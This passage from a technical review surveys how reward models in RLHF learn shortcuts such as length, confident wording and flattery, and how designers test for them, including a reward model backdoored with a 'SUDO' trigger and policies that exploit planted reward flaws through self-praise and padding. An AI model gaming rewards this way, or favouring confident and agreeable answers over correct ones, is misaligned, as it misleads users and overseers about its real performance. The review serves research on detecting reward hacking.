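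The same reward model doesn't always lengthen responses so much. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, also trained Qwen3-4B on it, but average length rose only from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. They used different prompts and a different training algorithm, and their count includes the model's reasoning before its answer. Length also remains a practical problem for commercial developers. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a rapid rise in length during RLHF, which the developers countered with their own length control.

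### Separating length from content

A longer answer can be better because the extra words can carry information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) therefore divides the quality that model judges perceive into desirability and information mass, and tests the effect of each. It is hard to remove the reward for length without also removing the reward for information.

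One approach is to build pairs of answers that differ in either length or content, but not both. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to change the length while keeping the meaning, or the content while keeping the length. They counted a reward model's preference as length-biased if more than half of the meaning-preserving rewrites reversed it, which happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs. However, they selected only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and used a small reward model with 3 billion parameters, so the figure isn't an estimate for preference data in general.

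Retraining the reward model on the rewritten pairs largely removed its preference for length. On human-labelled pairs where the better answer was clearly shorter, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is no better than guessing. Even so, the policy trained on the retrained model wrote answers about 45% shorter than the policy trained on the original did. After a statistical adjustment for length, its win rate against Llama 2 was 37%, compared with 19% for the policy trained on the original.

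Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the part of the score associated with length and subtract it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested this method on five reward models. It reduced the average correlation with length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all AlpacaEval prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, though, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. The pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts, whereas best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, did better by removing a direction associated with verbosity from the reward model's internal features, which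 reduced the average correlation within AlpacaEval prompts from 0.10 to 0.04.

Designers can also adjust the reward during reinforcement learning. Subtracting a fixed amount per token rewards brevity equally in good and bad answers, so a policy can gain reward simply by writing less. Li and colleagues instead divide the reward by 1 + α · (length / average length for that prompt), so an answer that scores close to zero gains almost nothing by being shorter. With their α of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

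They describe the rescaling as lossless, but Weng and colleagues found otherwise when they compared it with their own method. The algorithms in both studies generate a group of answers to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. When the answers are close in quality, even a small length adjustment can push a better-than-average answer below the average. In Weng and colleagues' analysis, the rescaling changed whether an answer would be reinforced or suppressed in 11.7% of cases. Their own method first decides from quality alone which answers to reinforce, then adds a bonus for the shorter ones among them. On Qwen3-4B, it kept all of the quality gain with answers about a third shorter than under training without length control, while the rescaling kept 75% of the gain.

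Simple length penalties can do more serious damage. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had changed neither accuracy nor confidence. They suggest that a length penalty makes the policy less likely to use words to express doubt.

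## Examining a reward model before it is used

Most shortcuts are harder to guess in advance than length. Designers can still test a reward model before training a policy on it, and several of these tests don't require them to know which shortcut to look for.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy on pairs held out from training. These pairs come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same kind of labels and the same correlations. A reward model that copies the length rule will score nearly 100% on pairs labelled by that rule. Similarly, a shortcut that predicted the labels in training will also predict them in the held-out pairs. Tien and colleagues' reward model for a feeding robot ranked over 97% of test pairs correctly, but the robot trained with it learned the wrong behaviour.

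Overall accuracy on a public benchmark can hide just as much, even though the benchmark's labels come from elsewhere. Fein and colleagues altered the internal features of five reward models to reduce their preference for confident wording. The models then scored hedged answers quite differently, but their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Similar corrections for length and for the order of answer options lowered it by only 0.8 points each. A designer who looked only at benchmark accuracy would have no reason to prefer the corrected models.

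### Pairs on which people and the rule disagree

An easy first step is to compare the reward model's accuracy with that of trivial rules on the same human-labelled test pairs. On WebGPT, for example, Singhal and colleagues' reward model was only about 6 points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer. The reward model can also be compared with the rule used to label its training data. If the two agree on nearly every pair, the reward model has probably inherited the rule's errors.

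If the reward model often departs from the rule, the designers need to know whether it does so where the rule conflicts with the intended goal. Only pairs that the rule and the goal rank differently can show this, because a copy of the rule and a model of the goal would rank the other pairs the same way.

Suppose a rule agrees with people on 95% of ordinary pairs. Reward model A ranks 99% of all pairs as the rule does. Reward model B agrees with people on 95% of the pairs that the rule gets right and on 80% of those that it gets wrong. (All these numbers are invented.)

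| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary pairs, labelled by the rule | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| The same 10,000 pairs, labelled by people | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 300 pairs on which people and the rule disagree, labelled by people | 1% | 80% |

Model A looks better on the rule's labels. Even 10,000 human labels don't show which model is better, since a gap this small could easily be due to chance. On the 300 disagreement pairs, A gets about 3 right and B about 240.

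Pairs in which people disagree with the rule are hard to find. If people disagree with it on 5% of pairs, they would have to judge about 6,000 random pairs to find 300. It takes fewer judgements to preselect pairs in which some other indicator contradicts the rule. If the rule prefers longer answers, for example, these could be pairs in which an answer key supports the shorter one. If people side with the indicator half of the time, 600 judgements are enough. The judges shouldn't see which answer the rule prefers.

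The resulting set contains only the kinds of disagreement the indicator can detect. For example, an answer key will identify long false answers but not long rude ones. The designers also can't tell from a poor score which feature the reward model is following.

### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual pairs directly test whether a reward model responds to a specific feature. The designers change that feature in an answer, leave everything else the same and compare the scores. If the feature doesn't affect quality, a consistent difference in score is evidence that the model has learned a shortcut or inherited an error from its training labels.

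*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether a reward model favoured answers containing the keyword "AI". For 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote pairs of answers with similar content, one with the keyword and one without. The reward model scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs, and by 0.61 points on average. Four reward models from other developers more often preferred the version without it, so the higher scores are unlikely to reflect better answers.

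Language models write most such pairs, and they often change more than the instruction asks for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is asked to change. In one example, a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference. Comparing only the original and the first rewrite would have wrongly attributed the 2-point rise to the change of letter.

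Their method therefore compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite:

effect of the feature = average of [r(rewritten to have it) − r(rewritten to lack it)].

Both texts have passed through the rewriting model, so side effects such as corrected typos occur in both and cancel out. The team tested this by adding typos to reviews that began with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, comparing originals with single rewrites showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the effect measured with double rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

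The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions and if the reward for them doesn't depend on the feature under test. The first condition can easily fail when that feature is length, because a model that lengthens an answer tends to add information and one that shortens it tends to remove some. The measured effect then includes the value of that information.

On several leading reward models, the double rewrite showed a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That may hold for the models they tested, but it isn't true in general, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared two rewrites and found that their reward models still favoured the longer version nearly twice as often as people did.

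### Counterfactual tests of five reward models

Fein and colleagues ran the broadest set of these tests, on the same five reward models as in their work on length. Where possible, they used fixed templates instead of rewrites, which can introduce unwanted changes.

To test for a bias against uncertainty, they put either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the same answer. They argue that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged incorrect one and a direct incorrect one. All five models instead preferred direct incorrect answers to hedged incorrect ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a policy on such a reward would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

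In another test, answers were labelled "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high". A reward model should favour a higher confidence label on questions where it ranks the correct answer first than on other questions. The correlation between the favoured confidence level and ranking the correct answer first was at most 0.35, and it was below 0.1 for two of the models.

Another test added a suggested answer to the user's question. The team used only questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion, so uncertainty couldn't justify ranking a user's wrong suggestion first.

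| Reward model | Agreed with an incorrect suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The right-hand column serves as a control. Each model had already ranked the correct answer first, so a correct suggestion shouldn't have changed the ranking, yet DeBERTa stopped ranking that answer first in 40% of cases. Some of its agreement with incorrect suggestions may therefore come from the change to the prompt rather than from the user's opinion. This doesn't explain the result for AllenAI's model, which almost always kept the correct answer first when the user suggested it but still favored incorrect suggestions more than half of the time.

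The order of the options also mattered. Moving the correct answer between positions A and D shifted the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model.

Finally, the team tested whether the reward models favored the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with individual language models. This isn't a counterfactual test, so it can't rule out that a language model whose style correlates with high rewards simply writes better answers.

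Most of these tests use questions with a checkable answer, because the researchers needed to know which answer was correct. The results may not carry over to advice or creative writing. Each test also covers only a feature the researchers had thought of.

### Regressing scores on named features

Regression can test many features at once without any rewriting. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features as present or absent in each answer in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were possible distractions, which the researchers call *spoiler features*. They then fitted the equation

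r(answer) = α + Σ β_f · (1 if the answer has feature f, otherwise 0) + error.

Each pair has its own constant α, which removes the influence of the shared prompt. Each β_f estimates how many points feature f adds when the other listed features stay the same. A large β_f for a spoiler feature is a warning sign.

The team applied this to a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, before and after it was trained on HH-RLHF. Training raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. This moved the reward towards its target, but eloquence still increased it considerably. Whether that is a fault depends on the intended goal, since people may reasonably prefer a well-written answer.

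After training, the reward model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label, even though it had trained on this dataset. GPT-4 Turbo's scores suggest that many of those labels were doubtful. In most pairs, its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness didn't favour either answer. Where they did, they supported the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked in line with the label both before and after training, but in only 34% of those it had ranked against the label both times. The reward model may have been right about some of the pairs in the second group. But both models may share a bias from similar pretraining data, so people would need to reread the disputed pairs.

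In a more direct test on 1% of the dataset, a small language model rewrote the answers to change their tone but keep their meaning, and agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by about 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

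The regression's results depend on which features are on its list. If eloquent answers also tend to be longer and length isn't on the list, the coefficient for eloquence will absorb part of the effect of length. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't systematically find new spoiler features and that different language models sometimes mark the same feature differently.

### Putting the reward into words

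OpenAI researchers developed a method that doesn't start from a list. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, search for a rubric (a written set of grading criteria) that leads a language model to the same preferences as the reward model. Their system, ARGO, repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. A second language model, the judge, uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the program measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
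3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics that match well.
4. The program revises the writer's prompt in light of what worked.

The team applied ARGO to two reward models. One was trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on preferences from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The best rubrics for the first model rewarded concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies", a confident tone and acceptance of the user's premise. The best rubrics for the second put more weight on accuracy, directness and following instructions. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't reflect only their tastes.

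Another reward model was trained on people's judgements of how web pages looked. The rubric that ARGO found for it gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model scored the better-looking page higher although its buttons were broken. It probably inherited this error from its labels, which recorded only which page looked better.

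For the ordinary users, rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs when ARGO trained on the reward model's scores, and about 64% when it trained on the users' own labels. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model averaging out noise in the labels. But even the more accurate rubrics get about a quarter of pairs wrong, and a shortcut that affects only some kinds of prompt could lie entirely within that quarter. The researchers note that a single rubric per domain may be too coarse.

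A rubric can also match the scores without describing what causes them. If the reward model scores long answers higher and long answers tend to contain more examples, a rubric that rewards examples will match fairly well. The judge's own preferences can also fill gaps in the rubric. Each criterion is therefore a hypothesis to test with counterfactual pairs.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test explanations as part of the search for them. They train a language model to propose specific behaviours that might explain why one answer scored higher than another. A rewriting model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

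Explainers trained on the results of such tests proposed explanations that passed 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the explainer and the reward model. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time without this training, and explanations from a fixed list of attributes passed about 20% of the time. Most explanations therefore fail, even those from trained explainers. About a quarter would pass if the edits moved scores up or down at random, so a single pass is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

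The method identified six suspected shortcuts from only 50 pairs scored by one 7-billion-parameter reward model. Padding and assertive wording were familiar, but a designer would probably not have thought to check for others, such as repeating details from the user's question, mentioning unrequested related uses, and adding precise uncertainty ranges to appear well calibrated. He and colleagues also describe a related system by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy that uses language models to repeatedly propose and test hypotheses about a reward model's biases.

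### Looking inside the reward model

A *saliency map* shows how strongly the score responds to a small change in each input. In robot tasks it can expose a shortcut directly, as when Tien and colleagues found that the slope of the score with respect to one input never changed sign. For text, the inputs are the numerical codes of the words, so the map shows which words influence the score but not why.

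*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how researchers used saliency to find the most influential words in a pair of answers. GPT-4o replaced those words with others of similar meaning, and a program repeated this until the reward model reversed its preference. In another test, the researchers added a warning to the better answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a statement to the worse answer that it was helpful and safe. They also tested a reward model deliberately corrupted to reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained the word "SUDO".

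The researchers then looked for traces of these reversals inside the reward models. At each word, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. A single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so it is hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that converts the hidden state h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs h from z. Its training minimises

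‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z),

where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. (The entries of z are never negative.) Because only a few entries can be active at a time, each tends to correspond to something more specific, such as a topic or a tone.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones, using either the raw hidden states or the sparse features. The table gives its accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness data. The first two rows are for the Skywork model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the last is for the corrupted model.

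| Alteration | Raw hidden states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Added warning or endorsement | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Trigger word | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The sparse features clearly contain usable information about the alterations, but the classifier may partly be recognising GPT-4o's style rather than anything that makes the reward unreliable, because GPT-4o rewrote every paraphrased pair and none of the unaltered ones. The added warnings also aren't neutral, since an answer that describes itself as misleading is arguably worse. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of alteration. Each generalised to new variants of the same kind, but a designer would still have to know which kind to train it on.

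A person could in principle discover unexpected influences on a reward model's score by reading the texts that activate the most influential sparse features. Applied work often starts instead with attributes that researchers already suspect. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, uses a similar encoder to learn which of a set of attributes, such as length and confidence, affect a reward model's scores.

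### Searching for bad answers with high scores

Instead of asking what the reward model favours, designers can search for answers that it gets badly wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide this search. To find bad answers with high scores, their method REFORM starts from a language model trained on reversed preference labels, which therefore tends to write bad answers. At each step it takes the k most probable next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

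r(prompt, answer so far + v) + α · log π(v),

where π(v) is the probability that this language model gives to v. The first term raises the reward and the second keeps the text fluent. To find good answers with low scores, the method starts from a normally trained model and minimises the reward instead. A find counts as a failure if the bad answer outscores the good answer from the original pair, or the good answer scores below the original bad one.

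The researchers compared REFORM with random changes and with rewrites based on a list of attributes, using two datasets about harmful and harmless answers. Both alternatives found bad answers with high scores but did poorly at finding good answers with low scores, whereas REFORM found both. REFORM also produced language-switching failures for reward models based on Qwen, but not for those based on Mistral. A fixed list of attributes would probably have missed that weakness.

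REFORM guides its search by scoring unfinished answers, but reward models learn from complete ones, so the guidance is imperfect. If REFORM finds no errors, that is only weak evidence that the reward model has none, because a policy in training can search far longer and isn't restricted to the k most probable tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang also relied on Google's Gemini to judge whether the answers were really good or bad.

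With heuristic labels, the choice of checker is critical. If the labels came from the length rule, the normally trained model would learn to write long answers and the reversed model short ones, so the search would look for short answers with high scores. A high score for a short answer is a departure from the length rule, not an error inherited from it. To find long false answers that score well, the designers would need starting models and a checker based on the intended goal rather than the length rule.

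### Measuring the distance to a trusted reward

When designers have a reward function they trust, they can compare the learned reward with it directly. But two reward functions can give different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward or adding a constant to it does not change which behaviour is best. In tasks with several steps, a programmer can also add bonuses for reaching promising states and subtract them when the agent leaves, which is called *potential shaping*. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that shaping leaves the optimal policies the same.

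Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance that ignores all three kinds of difference, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts both rewards to a standard form without shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of situations:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The distances Tien and colleagues measured for their larger network therefore imply that its output had a correlation of 0.91 with the coded reward in situations from the training data, but about zero in situations the trained policies reached.

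In the original experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it performed, even in new environments. But the measured distance depends on which situations the designers include, and they don't yet know which ones a policy will encounter. The conversion to standard form is also a problem because, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out, it requires evaluating learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

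Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC bounds how much reward a policy can lose by optimising the wrong function. However, *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is *sound*. A distance is sound if a small value guarantees that the loss is small compared with the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. In some environments that difference is itself tiny, so a loss within EPIC's bound can still be relatively large.

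Chat assistants have no trusted reward to compare a reward model with. If the labelling rule can score single answers, designers can use it as the reference. Each answer gets one score, so shaping only adds a constant for each prompt, which designers can remove by subtracting the prompt's average score before calculating the correlation. But a reward model that copied the length rule perfectly would have a distance of zero from it, so this comparison can reveal shortcuts the model learned but not errors it inherited from the rule.

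### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

The tests differ in how much the designers have to know beforehand.

| Test | What designers must supply | Can it reveal an unsuspected shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial rules | The rules | No |
| Disagreement pairs | Another indicator of quality, and human judges | It can show that something is wrong, but not what |
| Counterfactual pairs | The feature to change | No |
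| Regression on features | A list of features | No |
| Rubrics and proposed explanations | Pairs scored by the reward model | Yes, as a hypothesis |
| Classifier on sparse features | Examples of the failure | Only variants of a known kind |
| Guided search for failures | Starting models and a checker | Yes, as individual examples |
| EPIC | A trusted reward | It can show that the rewards differ, but not why |

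Open-ended methods help a designer find what to test, and counterfactual pairs are the best way to confirm a suspected flaw. The designer might read fifty high-scoring failures, notice that many repeat the user's question, and then measure how much repeating the question adds to the score when nothing else changes.

Designers cannot tell from a test alone whether a preference is an error. They need a standard other than the heuristic labels, which usually means asking people to judge the pairs. Language-model judges are cheaper, but they may share the reward model's faults. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery more than people did, so a designer who relied on them to check a reward model that favours flattery could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

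## Detecting exploitation while a policy is optimised

A reward model can pass every test before policy training and still mislead the policy, because those tests use existing answers. During training, the policy writes new answers, and the reward pushes it towards whichever kind scores highest. That kind may be too rare at first to appear in any test set. In the worked example, padded answers grew from 0.1% of the policy's output to 85%. Designers therefore also need tests that examine the policy during or after training.

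### Learned reward against a trusted measure

The most direct test is to score the policy's answers at intervals, using both the learned reward and a measure the designers trust more. If the learned reward keeps rising while the trusted measure falls, the policy is exploiting the reward.

Human judgements are the obvious trusted measure, but drawing a smooth curve takes a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. OpenAI had built this "gold" model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with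 best-of-n or with PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, using d = √KL as the distance from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in average gold score, α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β describes how fast further optimisation erodes the gain. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. According to these curves, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n, and at about seven times for reinforcement learning.

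The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. The proxy's own score kept rising past the peak, roughly in proportion to d, so tracking it would not have revealed the fall.

A growing gap between the two scores isn't enough to show that training has gone wrong. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and each extra proxy point brings only

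Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

gold points. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The gold score still rises throughout, so a policy can fall short of its learned reward and keep improving. Noise of this kind can't explain a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range that the proxy had learned from.

More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same pairs four times made no difference, but using four times as many pairs helped substantially. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew and β shrank, so the gold score peaked at a higher KL divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked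 at almost the same KL divergence.

There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Held-out loss may therefore be useful for comparing reward models trained on labels from the same source, though it doesn't measure whether the labels are right.

Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for a similar effect, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

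The main limitation is that the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up doesn't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Their curves therefore measure errors that the proxy introduced but not those it inherited from the labels. If the gold model overrated long answers, a proxy that copied this preference would have looked more accurate than one that didn't.

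### How far the data allow a policy to go

Later work extended the curves but didn't remove that limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4's judgements replaced gold scores. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

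Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, a policy trained on M comparisons and limited to a KL divergence of K can gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers and p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

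The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. The highest of N normally distributed values lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which gives the bound.

Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and p is 1% (an invented figure). The logarithm is then 8.7, and allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 can't raise the bound. More data raises the bound very slowly. Doubling the possible gain means raising the number of relevant comparisons to about its fourth power, such as from a thousand to a trillion.

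Real reward models do generalise to answers they haven't seen, so the theoretical model's assumptions are strict. Even so, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that designers should let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The bound indicates where gains must stop, but not how steeply the true score falls afterwards. It also assumes that the labels reflect the goal, so it can't account for a labelling rule's blind spots.

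### Training a new policy on the finished reward

Atari games come with a trusted measure of performance, the game score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. In most experiments, a scripted teacher compared clips less than two seconds long by the score earned in each. The reward model kept learning from new clips as the agent improved.

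The team then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the original agents, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their game score collapsed while their learned reward climbed steeply. Because the labels followed the game score, the reward models learned these loopholes as shortcuts rather than inheriting them from errors in the labels.

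The original agents also sometimes found loopholes, and their scores fell for a while as the learned reward rose. But the exploits then appeared in the clips sent for labelling, and the new labels corrected the reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) developed this into a general test. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler*, and a new agent trained on the finished reward the *relearner*. The sampler can do well even if the finished reward is wrong about behaviour that the sampler never tries. The relearner starts from a different point and may try that behaviour, so it can encounter those errors.

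In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot learned to run. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, with the number of labels fixed. Longer training made the samplers better but the relearners worse. With long training, most labelled clips showed good running. The researchers suggest that the reward model therefore learned little about the transition from bad running to good, which a new agent has to go through.

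Reward models failed in a different way in a small grid world, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The samplers stayed in that room, so the labels contained little information about the other one. Some reward models gave squares in the other room very high scores by accident. This didn't hurt the samplers' performance, but some relearners went to those squares and earned almost none of the true reward. Training the samplers for longer made no clear difference. Both environments are simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes.

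The test requires at least one more full training run. Several runs are better because results vary, and McKinney and colleagues trained five relearners on each reward for the running robot. For a chat assistant, designers would presumably restart from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning rather than from random parameters.

Someone also has to judge the new policy, although comparing two finished policies takes far fewer judgements than following a whole training run. A bad relearner can be a false alarm, because reinforcement learning may have failed to find what the reward favours. Scoring both policies with the learned reward distinguishes this failure from a flawed reward, as in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks. The trusted measure can also mislead. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised the character's death when labelling clips, but the game score does not penalise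 it, so a reward model that had learned their preferences perfectly would still disagree with the score.

Retraining can't reveal an error that both policies share. If the reward copies the length rule, the sampler and the relearner will both write long answers, and the comparison will show nothing unusual.

### Planting a known flaw

Designers who monitor a real training run don't know which flaws its reward contains, so they can't tell how many they missed. They can test their monitoring by adding a flaw on purpose and checking whether they detect it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a language model that grades answers against a rubric. Because the reward came from this judge rather than a reward model trained on preference pairs, the results show how policies find flaws in a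 score, but not how labels introduce them.

The policy received

reward = judge's score + 0.5 · (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0).

The four planted features were particular words or phrases (lexical), a fixed structure (format), warm closing remarks (tone) and statements that the answer was good (self-praise). The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. The policy exploited the planted feature in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features there.

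The table shows when exploitation began and how the trained policies scored on a benchmark for their own task (IFBench for VerInstruct) and on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark.

| Training data | Planted feature | Start of exploitation | Own task | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | Step 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
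| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | Step 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Exploitation lowered the score on the policy's own task in every case. But two of the exploiting policies trained on HealthBench still beat the starting policy, which scored 42.8. A designer who compared them only with the starting policy would have concluded that training had worked.

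Arena-Hard was a worse check. After training on VerInstruct, the self-praising policy scored higher on it than the policy trained without a planted flaw. A language model judges the responses in Arena-Hard, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the exploits happened to suit that model's preferences. Exploitation can look like progress when a second measure has the same weakness as the reward.

Features that accompanied good answers early in training tended to be exploited sooner. During the first 60 steps, self-praise was more common in bad answers than in good ones, and it was the last feature to take over on both datasets. Ordinary training on the task probably discourages such a feature at first, so the policy takes longer to start exploiting the bonus. This pattern is based on only six runs.

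The starting steps in the table also depend partly on how the start is defined. The team defined it as the step where the bonus had raised the average reward by a set amount and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. For the format feature, the starting step ranged from 301 to 443 depending on the thresholds.

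The team then built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers to identify a possible shortcut, then writes code to count how often the shortcut appears at different steps and narrow down when it began. The best version's estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, with 82 of those from the gradual format run. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 steps missed three of the six cases.

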